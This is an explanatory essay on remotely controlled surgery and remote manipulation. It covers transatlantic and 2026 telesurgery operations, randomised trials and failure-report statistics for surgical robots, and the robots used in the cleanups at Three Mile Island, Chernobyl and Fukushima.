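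The industry grew out of Satava's argument about keyhole surgery rather than the army's plan for the battlefield. SRI had put a computer and motors between the surgeon's hand and the instrument so that the two could be far apart. The same parts could also correct, shrink and steady the surgeon's movements at any distance. A hospital that already employed a surgeon got these benefits with her console a few metres from the patient. It didn't need to pay for a network or worry about losing the connection, and she could walk to the table if something went wrong.

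The early vocabulary can mislead because the technology came from work on operating at a distance. In 1998 a Belgian team did a stomach-banding operation with Mona and later reported it as successful "telesurgery", although nobody operated from another site. UIC still says telesurgery was introduced in 2000, the year the da Vinci was cleared.

### New York to Strasbourg

On 7 September 2001, Jacques Marescaux carried out the first transatlantic operation on a patient. He sat at a Zeus console in New York and removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, France, after rehearsing on pigs. The team called it the Lindbergh operation, after the first pilot to fly the Atlantic alone.

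The operation used a dedicated transatlantic connection. George and colleagues estimate that the telecommunications, which a French company donated, cost more than $1 million, and they think the operation was probably the most expensive ever performed. Four days later, the attacks of 11 September displaced it from the news. The operation proved that a surgeon could operate on a patient across an ocean, but it was too expensive for hospitals to offer for gallbladder removal.

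Mehran Anvari's service in Canada was a better test of whether telesurgery could be useful. His group at McMaster University and St Joseph's Hospital in Ontario wanted to bring the skills of a large teaching hospital to community hospitals in remote and rural areas. Anvari taught surgeons there over the network and operated on patients himself, removing sections of bowel and repairing the valve between the stomach and gullet to stop acid reflux. The commands travelled over a virtual private network (a protected channel through shared lines) rather than a dedicated cable. George and colleagues describe the operations as successful and numerous but give no figures for complications.

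Anvari thought surgery became extremely difficult, and sometimes nauseating, once the delay exceeded 200 ms. During an 18-day NASA mission to Aquarius, a seafloor laboratory off Florida, he used an SRI robot in the laboratory to carry out basic tasks from Ontario. The mission's researchers concluded that delay would be a serious obstacle to operating remotely on astronauts far from Earth.

### The long gap

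As late as 2018, George and colleagues wrote that long-distance telesurgery had happened in only a few cases. Cost was probably not the only reason, because Anvari had operated remotely without the million-dollar connection used in the Lindbergh operation.

The 2003 merger may have mattered more, because it removed Zeus, the commercial robot equipped for remote surgery, and left the market to a company whose customers did not need to operate remotely. In a 2008 experiment, surgeons in Denver and Cincinnati did use an adapted da Vinci to remove kidneys from four pigs in California. The longer connection had a 900 ms delay and lost parts of the video several times. According to UIC, worries about delay also held the field back.

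The military effort also faltered again. From the mid-2000s, DARPA backed Trauma Pod, an operating room with da Vinci arms where the patient would be the only person present. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* describes it stitching a simulated bowel and placing a tube in a blood vessel. The team demonstrated it successfully in 2007, but a change of command and new rules on federal spending ended the project before its final animal trials.

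Good evidence was also scarce. In January 2026, the Chinese researchers behind the randomised trial of urological telesurgery complained that three decades of work had produced many small studies without control groups and few solid findings, according to *Operacija pacienta, ki je od kirurga oddaljen 2.700 kilometrov* (2026), a Slovenian news article.

### The return of distance

That trial is one sign of China's lead in the revival. HealthDay's *Telesurgery Feasible for Urological Robotic Operations* (2026) reports that a team from the Chinese military's general hospital in Beijing randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local surgery. Another sign is that a Chinese company, MicroPort MedBot, makes the Toumai, the robot surgeons used for both of the best-known remote operations of 2026.

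Vipul Patel's team at AdventHealth, a hospital group in Florida, began its telesurgery trials in December 2023 by visiting hospitals in Asia to learn from them, according to AdventHealth. In WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026), Patel said that conditions had changed because robots were cheaper and more common and network connections were better.

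In June 2025, Patel operated from Florida to remove the prostate of a 67-year-old man in Angola. His colleagues were in the operating room, and he told ABC News' *Exclusive look at groundbreaking remote robotic surgery* that they would have taken over if the connection had failed. The commands went through Miami and Brazil, along what the American College of Surgeons describes as 10,000 miles (16,000 km) of optical fibre. Light takes about 160 ms to travel that far and back, yet Patel said he noticed no delay. This is weak evidence against the 150 ms limit that many surgeons quote, because it is one surgeon's impression of his own operation. He went on to complete ten operations between Florida and Angola.

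On 4 March 2026, Prokar Dasgupta operated remotely from The London Clinic to remove the prostate of Paul Buxton, a 62-year-old patient at St Bernard's Hospital in Gibraltar. Fox News gives the distance as 1,500 miles (2,400 km) and the delay between command and movement as 48 ms. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* gives the delay as 60 ms. Two urologists in Gibraltar were ready to take over. Buxton had planned to travel to London for the operation, so the remote procedure saved him the trip. The hospitals' public statements do not explain the backup plan in detail, as Libnanews' *Téléchirurgie* points out, so other hospitals can learn little from the case about preparing for a lost connection.

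The October operation in Florida covered a much shorter distance. On 25 October 2026, Patel operated from AdventHealth's hospital in Celebration on a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer who was 35 miles (56 km) away in Minneola. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) calls it the first telesurgery between two hospitals in the United States. A second surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, stayed with the patient.

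Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد* ("Remote surgery"), an Arabic article written after the Florida case, reports that the operation lasted 103 minutes and warns against making too much of who came first. A Saudi hospital had already announced 11 remote operations in August 2026, including the removal of a lobe of a lung. The article also cites a study that found no registered general surgeon in 1,180 American counties, which have a combined population of 15.1 million. The Minneola operation did not test telesurgery without a surgeon on site, because Moschovas was in the room.

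### What regulators have authorised

The FDA authorised Patel's research under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers use an uncleared device on patients to collect evidence about it. The exemption covered the Florida operation in October 2026, and the FDA had also authorised the trial that began in Angola. Headlines about "FDA-approved" telesurgery are easy to misread because, as Hindustan Times explains, such an exemption is not approval or clearance for clinical use. The researchers still have to assess the system's safety and effectiveness, and the network's reliability and protection against attack.

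Long before this, in 2001, the FDA cleared Socrates, a Computer Motion system that let an experienced surgeon guide a colleague at another site.

The Gibraltar operation was also part of a trial, and Fox News reported that hospitals were treating telesurgery as an emerging capability rather than a routine service. In September 2026, companies were still preparing for telesurgery in the United States, according to Kelly (2026) in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world*. Fred Moll, who now chairs XCath, which makes a robot for working inside blood vessels, was among those preparing. An American hospital could not yet buy a Toumai and offer remote prostate surgery routinely, and patients would have to join an authorised study to receive it.

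## How safe remotely controlled surgery has proved

Telesurgery carries the risks of robot-assisted surgery plus any risk the distance adds. Researchers measure the robot's effect by comparing robot-assisted surgery with open surgery, done through one large cut, or with ordinary keyhole surgery. They measure the effect of distance by comparing remote surgeons with surgeons who use the same robot beside the patient. A good result in one comparison does not imply a good result in the other.

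### The cervical cancer trial

Surgeons treat many early cervical cancers with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix and some of the tissue around them. Many had come to do this by keyhole surgery, with or without a robot. The evidence seemed to support them, as several groups had reviewed patients' records and found similar cancer outcomes after keyhole and open surgery, according to *Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer*.

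A randomised trial published in 2018 contradicted those records. Pedro Ramirez and his colleagues randomly assigned women with early cervical cancer to open surgery or to minimally invasive surgery, which is done through small cuts with either hand-held instruments or a robot. They had planned to enrol 740 women but stopped at 631 because the cancer was coming back more often in the minimally invasive group.

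| | Minimally invasive (319 women) | Open (312 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Free of disease at 3 years | 91% | 97% |
| Free of disease at 4.5 years | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Alive at 3 years | 93.8% | 99.0% |

*Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* reports that the difference at 4.5 years was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The risk of dying was about six times as high after minimally invasive surgery, but this estimate is less certain because few women died, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 20.

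The trial mostly tested ordinary keyhole surgery, though it is often cited as evidence against surgical robots. *Radical Hysterectomy for Early Stage Cervical Cancer* reports that only 15.6% of the minimally invasive group, about 50 women, had robot-assisted operations. The choice between robotic and hand-held keyhole instruments was not randomized, and 50 patients are too few to show whether the robot improved or worsened the outcome.

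The result doesn't show that robotic surgery is safe either. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* lists several proposed causes of the worse outcomes, including tumour size, earlier surgery on the cervix, and the uterine manipulator, an instrument used to move the womb during the operation. If the manipulator spreads cancer cells, it will do so whether the surgeon holds the other instruments or moves them from a console. Lack of skill is a weaker explanation, since the researchers had assessed the surgeons before the trial. Tumour size cannot fully explain the result, because a later review found worse outcomes even for tumours under 2 cm.

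The difference would not have been visible a month after surgery, when the evidence behind many clearances stops. The FDA cleared surgical robots for operations such as removing a womb or prostate on the basis of 30 days of follow-up, according to an agency statement reprinted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA urges caution when using RAS devices in mastectomy*. In a 2019 warning, the FDA said it had not authorised any surgical robot for treating or preventing cancer. So a surgeon can use a cleared robot to remove a cancerous prostate, although the FDA has not assessed whether the patient is as likely to stay free of cancer as after another kind of operation.

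Results for one cancer are also a poor guide to results for another, because the surgery is different. For rectal cancer, *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* reports that robot-assisted operations took longer in some series, especially while surgeons were learning. The extra time matters most for elderly or frail patients, for whom a long anaesthetic is riskier. Hernias and bleeding where the instruments go in were about as common as with keyhole surgery. In an emergency, though, the team has to undock the robot before opening the patient, an extra step compared with ordinary keyhole surgery.

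### Remote and local surgeons on the same robot

The best evidence on distance comes from a Chinese trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, published in the *BMJ* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 72 patients at five sites to telesurgery or local surgery, both using Edge Medical's MP1000 robot. Forty needed the whole prostate removed because of cancer, and 32 needed part of a kidney removed because of a tumour. In the telesurgery group, surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in four other cities, 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing. The patients did not know which kind of surgery they had received.

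An operation counted as a success if it met four conditions:

1. The surgeon followed the planned steps.
2. There was no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or a neighbouring organ.
3. The team did not have to change methods, for example by switching from the remote surgeon to a local one.
4. No equipment fault postponed the operation.

This mainly measures reliability. One of the five Brazilian operations that Artifon and colleagues describe would have failed the third condition, even though the bedside surgeon who took over finished it without complications. An operation that met all four conditions but left cancer behind would have counted as a success.

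The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that telesurgery's success rate was no more than a set margin, here 10 percentage points, below that of local surgery. If local surgery succeeded 98% of the time, telesurgery could succeed 88% and still be within the margin. The researchers had no earlier telesurgery trial to guide them, so they considered the risk of having to switch to a local surgeon and looked at early reports on the da Vinci, which gave success rates from 79.2% to 96.5%. A 10-point margin is reasonable if most failures mean that another surgeon takes over at a second console a few steps from the patient, but it would be far too wide for failures that injure people.

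### The result

The published success rates are 36 out of 36 for telesurgery and 34 out of 36 for local surgery. These include results that the researchers estimated with a statistical model for nine patients who withdrew without having their assigned operation, mostly because they did not trust the Chinese robot or telesurgery. Among the patients who stayed in the trial, all 32 remote operations and 30 of the 31 local ones succeeded. One of the two published local failures therefore seems to have come from the model.

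The one failure happened before the patient was anaesthetised, when a piece of equipment crushed a cable and the hospital had to postpone the operation for three days. The accident had nothing to do with where the surgeon was and could also have happened in the telesurgery group, so the trial is not evidence that telesurgery is more reliable.

The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which start with a range of plausible values and update it with the data. They estimated that telesurgery's success rate was 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% probability that the true difference was between 3 points lower and 15 points higher. There was a 99% probability that telesurgery fell short by no more than the 10-point margin.

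For the 63 patients who stayed in the trial, the same method gave a much narrower range, from 0.1 points lower to 3 points higher. That is surprisingly precise for so few patients, probably in part because the model's starting assumptions gave considerable weight to success rates very close to 100%.

No remote operation needed the backup console. Mean network delays ranged from 20 to 48 ms, and no route lost more than 1.5 video frames per operation on average. Because the connection was good throughout, the trial provides little evidence of how telesurgery performs on a poor one.

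Most medical results were also similar. Median blood loss was 50 ml in both groups, and nobody died, needed a transfusion or had a second operation. One telesurgery patient had a heart attack and needed coronary artery treatment, which the researchers considered not directly related to the surgery. The median operation took 151.5 minutes remotely and 135 minutes locally.

The paper gives the adjusted difference in operating time as 13.67 minutes, but this is probably a misprint. The confidence interval runs from 25.22 minutes shorter to 29.61 minutes longer with telesurgery, with a midpoint of about 2 minutes longer. The printed figure matches the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) calculated from that interval. Either way, the trial was too small to rule out telesurgery adding nearly half an hour.

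Two results favoured telesurgery. Pathologists found cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue in 3% of the telesurgery group and 16% of the local group, which can mean that the surgeon left some cancer behind. These percentages represent one patient and five patients, and the researchers said the difference needed further study. Remote surgeons also reported a much lower workload, with a median score of 29 against 48, but they knew which kind of surgery they were doing, and enthusiasm for telesurgery may have affected their scores.

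The surgical team judged whether its own operation had succeeded, although the criteria were set in advance and the team's judgement could be checked against video recordings. Edge Medical employed at least one member of the research team. The conditions were also favourable: each surgeon had done more than 500 robot-assisted operations, engineers inspected the lines beforehand, and the trial excluded patients with severe heart disease or a body mass index above 30.

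### The earlier trial without a control group

*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase I trial, an early test of whether a treatment is safe enough to study further. Surgeons used the same model of robot to operate on 18 patients who were 450 to 2,200 km away. Eleven had their prostate removed and seven had part of a kidney removed. The average network delay ranged from 16.6 ms on the shortest route to 53.3 ms on the longest, and no video frames were lost.

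| | *BMJ* trial, remote | *BMJ* trial, local | Phase I trial, remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the comparison | 32 | 31 | 18 |
| Completed as planned | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer at the edge of the tissue | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Last follow-up | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 months |

Four of the 18 patients had minor complications, mainly fever, infection or pain. This rate cannot be compared with the *BMJ* trial's, which included only more serious complications. At the longer follow-up of ten months, none of the kidney tumours had returned. But the largest differences in the cervical cancer trial appeared after several years, and neither telesurgery trial has followed patients that long.

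Tai and colleagues concluded that telesurgery did not increase the surgeons' workload, but they had no local operations for comparison. They justified their sample of 18 patients by saying that they expected a 90% success rate and wanted to measure it to within 5 percentage points, but the standard formula gives about 138 patients for that.

There is even less evidence outside these trials. Aksakal and colleagues searched for every clinical study of telesurgery for prostate cancer published up to June 2025 and found six, with seven patients in total. None of the studies reported a technical failure, which is encouraging, but a hospital is more likely to publish a report of its first remote operation if it goes well.

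### What a few dozen operations can rule out

The worst disasters in telesurgery should be rare, so a small trial will probably not include one. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is *p* in each operation. The chance of getting through *n* operations without one is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small numbers of operations, the answer is close to

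*p = 3 / n*

By the rule of three, if no disaster occurs in a series of operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the disaster rate is about three divided by the number of operations. For 36 operations, that limit would be about 8%, or one disaster in every 12 operations. Surgeons operated remotely on only 32 patients in the *BMJ* trial, so the limit is about 9%.

| Operations without a disaster | Highest rate still plausible |
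|---|---|
| 18 | 17% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The disaster rate may be far below 9%, but the trial cannot show whether the procedure is very safe or fairly dangerous. If telesurgery killed one patient in 100, there would be a 72% chance of no deaths in 32 operations, compared with 97% if it killed one in 1,000.

Some dangers also arise only when two things go wrong together. Suppose the connection fails in one operation in 100 and serious bleeding occurs in one in 100. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide in about one operation in 10,000. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 30,000 operations without such a coincidence. Researchers could learn more, and much sooner, by deliberately disconnecting the console in rehearsals and timing how long the local team takes to control the bleeding.

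### Reports of failures

Robot-assisted surgery is far more common with the surgeon in the room than at a distance. Surgeons did more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). When a device malfunctions or may have harmed a patient, manufacturers and hospitals report it to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

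Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, wrote software to sort through the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, during a period in which American surgeons did about 1.75 million robot-assisted operations. The common failures were often quite mundane:

- **Broken or burnt pieces** fell into the patient in 1,557 cases, and the team usually had to stop and look for them.
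- **Electrical faults** such as sparks from an instrument or a damaged cover accounted for 1,111 reports, with 193 injuries.
- **Instruments that did not do what the surgeon wanted** accounted for 1,078, with 52 injuries and two deaths. Some moved without a command, while others simply did not work.
- **System errors and video problems** appeared in only 7.4% of the reports, but in 59% of the cases where surgeons had to abandon the robot for another method.

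A report of a death does not show that the robot caused it. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. Half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, 7% listed a mistake by the staff, and almost a third contained no usable information. By contrast, 62% of the injury reports involved a malfunction.

Often several things went wrong together. In one chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation dragged on, the gas holding the chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. It would be hard to say whether the machine or the people caused that injury, and recording it in a database under a single event type will not settle the question.

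*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is more recent and covers many more operations. Hsieh and Huang found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025. Using an estimate of 15.9 million operations, they calculated rates of 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000. The earlier totals work out at about 80 injuries and 8 deaths per 100,000, but the difference does not necessarily mean that the robots have become safer.

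### Why the reports cannot give rates

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to calculate event rates, follow changes over time or compare devices. People do not report every event, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database does not record how often each device is used.

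The apparent fall in deaths per operation may be partly due to how the operations were counted. Alemzadeh's team counted operations in the United States. The later study's 15.9 million probably includes other countries, because it is so close to Intuitive's worldwide total of 20 million since the da Vinci was introduced. If so, the later study divided deaths by a larger number of operations, many of them in places where hospitals have less reason to report problems to an American agency.

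Reporting habits also change. Reports rose to about 1,000 per 100,000 operations in 2013, from an average of 550 up to 2011, but the rate of reported injuries and deaths hardly changed. By 2013 the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and newspapers and the FDA had raised concerns about robotic surgery.

Other sources suggest that many incidents are missing from the database. Hospitals that had published their own figures by that time had malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate in the database. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes a later count from the manufacturer, covering all 1.84 million operations done worldwide in 2022 with two da Vinci models. Teams called off 0.07% of them, or 70 per 100,000, while Hsieh and Huang found 2.1 per 100,000 in the FDA reports. The two studies may define an aborted operation differently, but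 a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain without a great deal of under-reporting.

Hsieh and Huang also found that injury reports were about 30 times as frequent for the da Vinci SP, which works through a single cut, as for the more common X and Xi models. That is a good reason to investigate the SP, but surgeons may use it for different operations and may report more problems with a less familiar machine. Hsieh and Huang called for registries that follow patients from the start, which would give a proper count of both operations and injuries.

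Studies that count operations suggest that the da Vinci surgical robot is reliable. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. The system malfunctioned in 1.0% of operations. Malfunctions forced surgeons to switch to another method in 0.09% and injured the patient in 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The injury figure excludes injuries that surgeons cause while the robot is working properly.

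A new robot may not match that record. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* cites a study in which the Hugo, made by Medtronic, had technical failures in 14% of operations, compared with 0.5% for the da Vinci. No harm to patients was reported, and Medtronic has since released a software update that addressed many of the failures. The remote operations in both Chinese trials also used a newer robot, so the da Vinci's millions of operations do not make up for the small number of telesurgery patients.

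### A surgeon in every group

Surgeons controlled the instruments in every group of the cervical cancer trial and the *BMJ* trial, so neither can show whether a surgeon is safer than a computer.

The failure reports also cannot show whether remote control is safer than autonomy. An autonomous robot would depend on much the same hardware, so it could also drop a broken instrument piece into a patient or lose its video. Data on surgeons' mistakes would be more relevant, but Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that people are less likely to report those to the FDA.

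## Remote manipulation in nuclear plants, mines and the deep sea

The cleanup at Three Mile Island was the first large trial of the remote repair that Minsky had proposed, and the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were harder trials. In mines and on the sea floor, companies have used remote machines for routine work as well as in emergencies.

### Three Mile Island

Workers in heavy protective gear first tried to enter the reactor building on 21 May 1980 but could not open the door, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). They got in two months later, but the basement stayed closed to people. Thousands of gallons of water had flooded it during the accident, carrying pieces of fuel and radioactive caesium, and the caesium had soaked into the concrete.

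William "Red" Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his students built three machines for the basement. The first, the Remote Reconnaissance Vehicle, carried cameras, lights and radiation detectors down in November 1984, while technicians steered it from outside the building. Michal (2009) writes in *Red Whittaker and the robots that helped clean up TMI-2* that they knew little about what it would encounter, and that the plant was so new that nobody was sure whether the builders had hung all the doors. Until then, people had seen the basement only through small optical probes (Konstantinov, Joosten and Neboyan, *Nuclear power and the electronics revolution*, 1985).

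Whittaker's team kept the vehicle simple. They chose wheels because tracks could fail in more ways and were harder to clean. They sealed the body so that jets of water could wash off the contamination before a worker in a protective suit approached to change a tool. Power, commands and video passed through one cable, which wound around a reel on the vehicle, according to *Robotics development at TMI-2*. An identical vehicle stayed outside for training and testing tools.

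If the vehicle had broken down, the radiation would have kept anyone from fetching it. *Reliability analysis of the RRV-1 robot* describes how engineers looked for faults that could strand it and then made it more reliable. A robot like this has to be more reliable than most machines, because a fault that a mechanic could fix in ten minutes may permanently disable it if no one can reach it.

The second machine drilled samples from the basement walls, which showed how deep the contamination went and so how much concrete had to come off. The vehicle later carried vacuums and water jets for cleaning. After four years, the radiation had fallen far enough for people to go in briefly.

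The third machine, the Workhorse, was the closest to the versatile hands that Minsky wanted, but nobody ever used it. Whittaker told Michal that better tools had allowed the smaller machines to do its work. Bares, another of the builders, said in WITF's *After TMI accident in '79, this Carnegie Mellon team pitched a novel* (2019) that the team had tried to make a Swiss Army knife, but the result was complicated and not very reliable, so he was rather glad it never went in. Both explanations may be true. The simple vehicle became versatile because people kept fitting new tools to it as they learned what the work in the basement required. That method is good when a cleanup can take years, but it would be much less useful in the first week of an accident.

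People also did much of the work themselves. To remove the damaged fuel, crews stood on a shielded platform above the reactor and worked with long-handled tools under about 40 feet (12 m) of water, which absorbed most of the radiation. This fits fairly well with Akin and colleagues' broad definition of telepresence, which would include a long wrench.

Nobody has a good figure for the radiation dose the robots spared workers. Surveys in 1987 and 1988 suggested that decontamination had reduced the radiation in the basement, but there were too few readings to show how much each method had contributed. The right comparison is also unclear, because without the robots the work would probably have waited. Michal puts the basement cleanup at 14 years and $1 billion, though $1 billion is close to the usual figure for cleaning up the whole plant. Either way, the cleanup cost far more than the few million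 dollars Minsky had hoped for.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 threw graphite and fuel onto the roofs around the reactor. Soviet teams tried to clear the roofs with machines ranging from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers, but radiation, moisture and debris disabled one after another. Yuri Semiolenko, the official responsible for decontaminating the plant, admitted these failures at a robotics conference, as Anderson reported in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup*.

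Valery Legasov, a chemist who advised the Soviet government on the Chernobyl accident, said that the robots' control electronics failed in strong radiation even when the ground was level. ChernobylX's *News 5.3.2021* (2021) quotes him as saying that radio-controlled bulldozers worked better, as did ordinary vehicles with a driver in a lead-lined cab. Radiation leaves electric charge trapped in the insulating layers of a transistor, and the charge builds up until the transistor no longer switches when it should. A bulldozer with a driver needs few transistors, and a lead-lined cab protects the driver while he uses his own eyes and hands.

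The bulldozers could not clear the roofs, so soldiers and reservists did it with improvised lead armour. History vs. Hollywood's *Footage of Chernobyl Biorobots Cleaning the Roof* gives their number as 3,828 and says that each spent at most two minutes there. Gizmodo puts the limit at 40 seconds. The two figures agree better than they seem to:

- At the 1,000 rads an hour that Anderson gives for the ruin, a man absorbs about 33 rads in two minutes.
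- At the 3,000 roentgens an hour that Gizmodo gives for part of the roof, he absorbs about the same in 40 seconds, since a roentgen is roughly a rad.

American nuclear workers are allowed up to 5 rem a year. A rem is about equal to a rad for this type of radiation, so each man may have received more than six years' allowance in one visit. If all of them did, the total was about 126,000 person-rads. This rough estimate indicates how much dose a dependable machine could have prevented. The machine would not have needed to last long, because the men, at two minutes each, spent less than 128 hours on the roof in total.

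*Intelligent Robotics and Remote Systems for the Nuclear Industry* (Wehe, Lee and colleagues, 1989) says that robots had played "critically important roles" after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. That is fair for Three Mile Island but hard to reconcile with Semiolenko's account of Chernobyl. Even *STR-1 Specialized transport robot*, an admiring history of one of the rovers used there, says that robots did not play the decisive role on the roofs.

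Semiolenko blamed bureaucracy and the lack of a US-Soviet agreement for the Soviet failure to use American robots. But a robot that had not yet been built would have come too late. Whittaker's first vehicle arrived at Three Mile Island seven months after the contract and entered the basement seven months later. At Chernobyl, workers finished the concrete and steel shelter over the ruin about seven months after the explosion. Minsky had argued for developing capable mechanical hands before anyone knew what they would be for, and Chernobyl is probably the best evidence that he was right.

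In 1997 an American and Ukrainian team studied what remote machines could do inside the temporary shelter at Chornobyl. In *Needs Assessment for Remote Systems Technology at the Chornobyl Unit 4 Shelter*, Carteret, Hamel and colleagues (1997) were confident that machines could reliably reduce workers' exposure. They advised starting with simple, robust ones in places that were easy to reach. They doubted that the shelter's staff would think the machines worth their price unless somebody put pressure on them to reduce doses. Sending a person is cheaper where the rules allow a high dose and wages are low, so the demand for remote machines depends partly on the exposure limit.

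### Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan was well known for its robots, but the nuclear authorities had none ready for an emergency. In *American robots in Japan highlight nuclear safety myth*, Tobe (2011) blames this partly on overconfidence in the safety of Japanese reactors.

The American company iRobot donated six robots, and Brooks describes their work in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*. He co-founded the company, so he is not a neutral witness. Four of the robots were PackBots, small tracked vehicles that weighed 18 kg each and had a long arm. Operators from the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the plant, watched the pictures and steered the robots through doors with awkward handles. None of the reactors had digital monitoring, so often the most useful thing a PackBot could do was point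 its camera at a dial. The other two robots, which were larger, moved debris, cut through fences and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner.

Thick concrete blocks radio signals, so operators sometimes sent PackBots in pairs and used the nearer one to relay the signal. If a robot lost contact altogether, the operator could do nothing, but a small amount of autonomy could let the robot retrace its path until the connection returned.

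A cable avoids the radio problem, but the robot can be stranded if the connection fails. In October 2011 Quince, a Japanese robot that could climb the plant's steep stairs, lost its cable connection on the way back from an upper floor of Unit 2, and TEPCO had to leave it there. Later robots failed in other ways. In 2015 a snake-shaped robot got stuck inside Unit 1. In 2017 operators pulled a cleaning robot out of Unit 2 after about two hours because radiation was darkening its camera picture. Debris then jammed the tracks of the scouting robot that followed it.

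Training was a weakness too. According to Tobe, the two American companies that supplied robots found that TEPCO had picked senior employees to operate them, although 20-year-olds who played video games were better at it. The failures also prompted the US military's research agency to hold the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots.

The cleanup still required people as well as robots. When Brooks visited in 2014, about 6,000 people were working at the site in rotation to limit their radiation doses. A PackBot was still measuring radiation in places where a person could spend only a few minutes a year.

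### Fuel and debris in the same building

TEPCO is doing two kinds of remote work at once at Fukushima's Unit 2, which allows an unusually good comparison. One involves fuel assemblies in the pool beside the reactor, which were not part of the meltdown. The other involves fuel debris, a solidified mixture of melted fuel and metal, inside the reactor's containment vessel.

TEPCO began work on the pool in June 2026, after cutting an opening in the wall of the building. A remotely controlled set of three cranes lifts each assembly into a shielded container. The Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026) reported in mid-August that workers had removed 28 unused assemblies and seven of the 587 spent ones. UA.News' *126 fuel assemblies removed from Fukushima reactor No. 2* reported that the total had reached 126 of 615 by 19 October and that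 each removal took less than an hour. The crew had practised on dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight.

That works out at about ten assemblies a week from mid-August. At the same rate, the remaining 489 would take just under a year of working time. TEPCO has paused to inspect the equipment and make space in the storage pool that receives the fuel. It plans to restart around spring 2027 and finish by March 2029, which looks achievable. In November, workers said the removal was going smoothly (*Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly*, 2026).

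By contrast, TEPCO has removed only about 0.9 g of debris in two attempts, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Particle News' *TEPCO shows 22-meter snake-like arm for next Fukushima debris trial* gives 0.9 milligrams per attempt, which seems to be a mistake. Around 880 tonnes remain in the plant, according to AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026), so the samples are about a billionth of the total. To finish within 30 years, machines would have to remove about 80 kg every day.

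For the first two attempts, in 2024 and 2025, workers used a telescopic device like a fishing rod and had to adjust its position by hand on site. The first attempt ran months late because of problems with its cameras and with the order of the pipes that pushed the device in, according to The Independent. The pipes were outside the reactor, where people could reach them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that TEPCO suspended the work in September 2024 when two cameras inside the reactor stopped working.

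The replacement is a 22 m jointed arm weighing 4.6 tonnes. The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID), which developed it with TEPCO, has been working on the inspection since 2017 and handed the arm over in April 2026, according to IRID's *Research and development of the robot arm, an access and survey device* (2026). The work took so long that some parts deteriorated with age before the arm had entered the reactor, and TEPCO reported in February that it had replaced them.

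TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), a progress report from July, describes two kinds of control. The long arm has to pass through an opening with only 10 to 20 mm to spare. Operators run movement programs that engineers developed on full-size copies of the opening, rather than steering the arm by hand, and watch joint angles, camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings. They directly control a pair of smaller remote arms, housed in a sealed metal box beside the long arm's base, that change the long arm's tools and cameras and pack up the samples.

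The July report also described a fault in the arm's third joint, where the brake would not open. Each joint has a brake that a permanent magnet holds shut when the power is off, so a power cut leaves the arm locked in place. To move the joint, the computer switches on an electromagnet that cancels the permanent one, and a spring pulls the brake open. The wiring and voltage at the third joint were fine, and shaking the motor did not help, so TEPCO concluded that the motor had to be replaced. A brake like this keeps the arm from falling, but it can also fail in the locked position, which would be a serious problem if the arm were already inside the reactor.

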